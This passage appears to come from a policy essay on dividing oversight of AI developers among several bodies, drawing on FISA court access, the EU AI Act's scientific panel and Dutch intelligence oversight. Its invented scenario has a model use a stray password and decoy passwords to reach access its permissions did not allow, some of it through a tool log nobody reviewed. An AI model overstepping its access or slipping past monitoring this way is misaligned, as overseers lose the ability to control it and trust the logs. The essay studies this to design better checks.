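One oversight body can also monitor another. A 2024 law allows the leaders of both parties in each chamber of Congress and on the intelligence and judiciary committees to attend hearings of the FISA court and its appeals court, or to send cleared staff instead. The Record's *Congressional leaders given access to surveillance court in bid for more transparency* reports that the Justice Department wrote the attendance procedures and offered online training for visitors.

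A former official warned The Record that members or their staff might leak secrets by accident. Glenn Gerstell, once the NSA's top lawyer, doubted that visitors would understand what they saw, because the exchange over drafts may already have removed the troublesome parts. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center expected few members to find the time, and thought those who did might give colleagues a biased or faulty account. She saw more value in the law's requirement for transcripts that the committees can obtain.

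In January 2026 Adam Klein, a former chairman of PCLOB, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that complicated executive branch procedures appeared to have made the access hard to use. In *Review and Reform*, Klein (2026) pointed out that the executive has no inherent authority to decide who enters a court. He supported a bill that would remove the obstacles but keep essential security restrictions. If Congress wants its committees to watch a closed AI court, it should have the court send them transcripts directly, along with the draft requests that the government changed or withdrew.

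The Council of Europe's human rights commissioner suggested other ways for legislators to stay in contact with expert overseers. These proposals, reprinted in cyberwar.nl's *25 recommendations on democratic and effective oversight of national security services* (2015), would give a parliamentary committee a role in appointing the experts, let parliament ask them to investigate particular matters, and require them to appear at the committee's hearings.

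### Europe's scientific panel for AI

Among AI laws, the EU AI Act comes closest to dividing oversight among several bodies. It creates a scientific panel of independent experts, who can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The panel may do so if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at European level or is powerful enough to fall under the act's strictest duties. The Commission can then demand documents, test the model, and require the company to reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the market. The panel cannot order any of this, and the Commission does not have to act on an alert. A company can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

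The Commission adopted the panel's rules in March 2025 and invited experts to apply for up to 60 seats. Under the act's original timetable, the power to send alerts and the Commission's power to act on them both started on August 2, 2026.

The panel probably cannot do much about internal use. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Its introductory text says that a model used only for internal processes should generally not count as on the market, unless it is essential to a product or affects people's rights. But it also says that the most powerful models should always be subject to the relevant duties. Kwon and Casper think the act covers most internal models anyway, but a developer could argue that a model doing AI research is still part of development.

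Even if the law applies, the experts have to suspect a problem first. They can ask the Commission to request information from a company, but they have little outside evidence to start from when a model is unreleased.

### One password and four overseers

Suppose Congress has divided the work among an agency, a closed court, an expert board and a committee. By law, if a model gets around a restriction, its developer must report this to both the agency and the board within a day, and the model loses the access it misused until it passes an independent test.

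The engineer finds the stray password on a Monday. The developer reports it on Tuesday and attaches the written dissent from its safety team, as the law requires. That evening the agency orders the developer to keep the model off the shared machines, though the model can continue its research elsewhere. The agency sends copies of the order to the court, the board and the committee.

The agency's engineers then leave 200 decoy passwords where the model can find them. According to the developer's logs, the model uses nine of them. The developer contests the order, and the judge has a week to rule. The company's lawyers argue that using a password from a shared file isn't getting around a restriction, since nobody told the model not to. The judge disagrees, because the password gave the model access that its permissions did not. The judge upholds the order and publishes a one-page summary without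 the developer's name.

The board studies the whole program and doesn't take part in that decision. Eight months later, it reports that three developers have had similar incidents and that the agency acted against only two of them. By then the committee has received the reports, the order, the test results, the full ruling and the board's study. It asks the agency's director in closed session why the third developer got different treatment. If the committee thinks the law is too strict or too weak, its members can try to change it.

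### How the arrangement could fail

Dividing the work need not delay the urgent step, because the agency can act alone for the first week. The Dutch panel also shows that a second approval can take days instead of months. Delay is more likely after the ruling, if an appeal takes a long time or the developer replaces the model and asks for a new decision. Congress could deal with replacement models by applying the order to access to the shared machines instead of to a particular model, so that any successor would have to pass the test before using them.

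An agency that wants the model might never issue an order, and then the judge would have nothing to rule on, so the developer has to report to the board as well. If the agency did nothing, the board could tell the committee at once, without waiting for its yearly study. Letting the board take the developer to court would be a stronger remedy, but suing is probably an executive power, so the president could then dismiss the board's members.

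Secrecy rules could create another gap. The file includes the classified result of a government test of an earlier model, and the agency that produced it might refuse to let the other bodies see it. The Venice Commission discusses a similar rule in intelligence, which lets a service that supplies information control who else may see it, and recommends exempting overseers. Congress would need to write that exemption into law, but it could not solve the problem for work that spans several countries. TIB cites a finding by a group of national overseers that nobody fully supervises their intelligence services' joint operations. A developer that trains a model in one country and uses it for research in another could similarly escape full supervision.

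Having four overseers also means many more people could leak secrets. A rival would pay well for a description of how the developer trains its models, and an investigator would struggle to find the source among four staffs. The committee can judge the other overseers without holding copies of the model or its training methods. Its staff could read the raw logs in a secure room when they doubted a summary. That would reduce the damage from a leak, but a committee member could still read the file aloud in the Senate.

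Most worryingly, each overseer may rely on another to have checked the facts. There is a hint of this in the Netherlands, where a minister had signed all 206 approvals that TIB found unlawful in 2025. Many of the faults were simple omissions. TIB partly blames decisions, mainly by the civilian service, to do less legal checking before sending requests. The service's staff may have expected TIB to catch their mistakes, although TIB does not say so.

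In the invented case, the agency relied on the developer's logs and counted nine uses of the decoy passwords. It missed another 14 that the model made through the tool whose separate log nobody reviews. The judge accepted the agency's count, as did the developer's lawyers, who had no reason to suggest a higher one. The committee saw the same number in the test report and the ruling and took this as confirmation, although both figures came from the developer's logs.

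Congress could require each overseer to state which facts it had checked itself and which it had taken from someone else. It could also have the board repeat a random sample of the agency's tests by a different method. For this test, the board's engineers could use decoy passwords that alert them whenever anyone tries one, and they would count 23.
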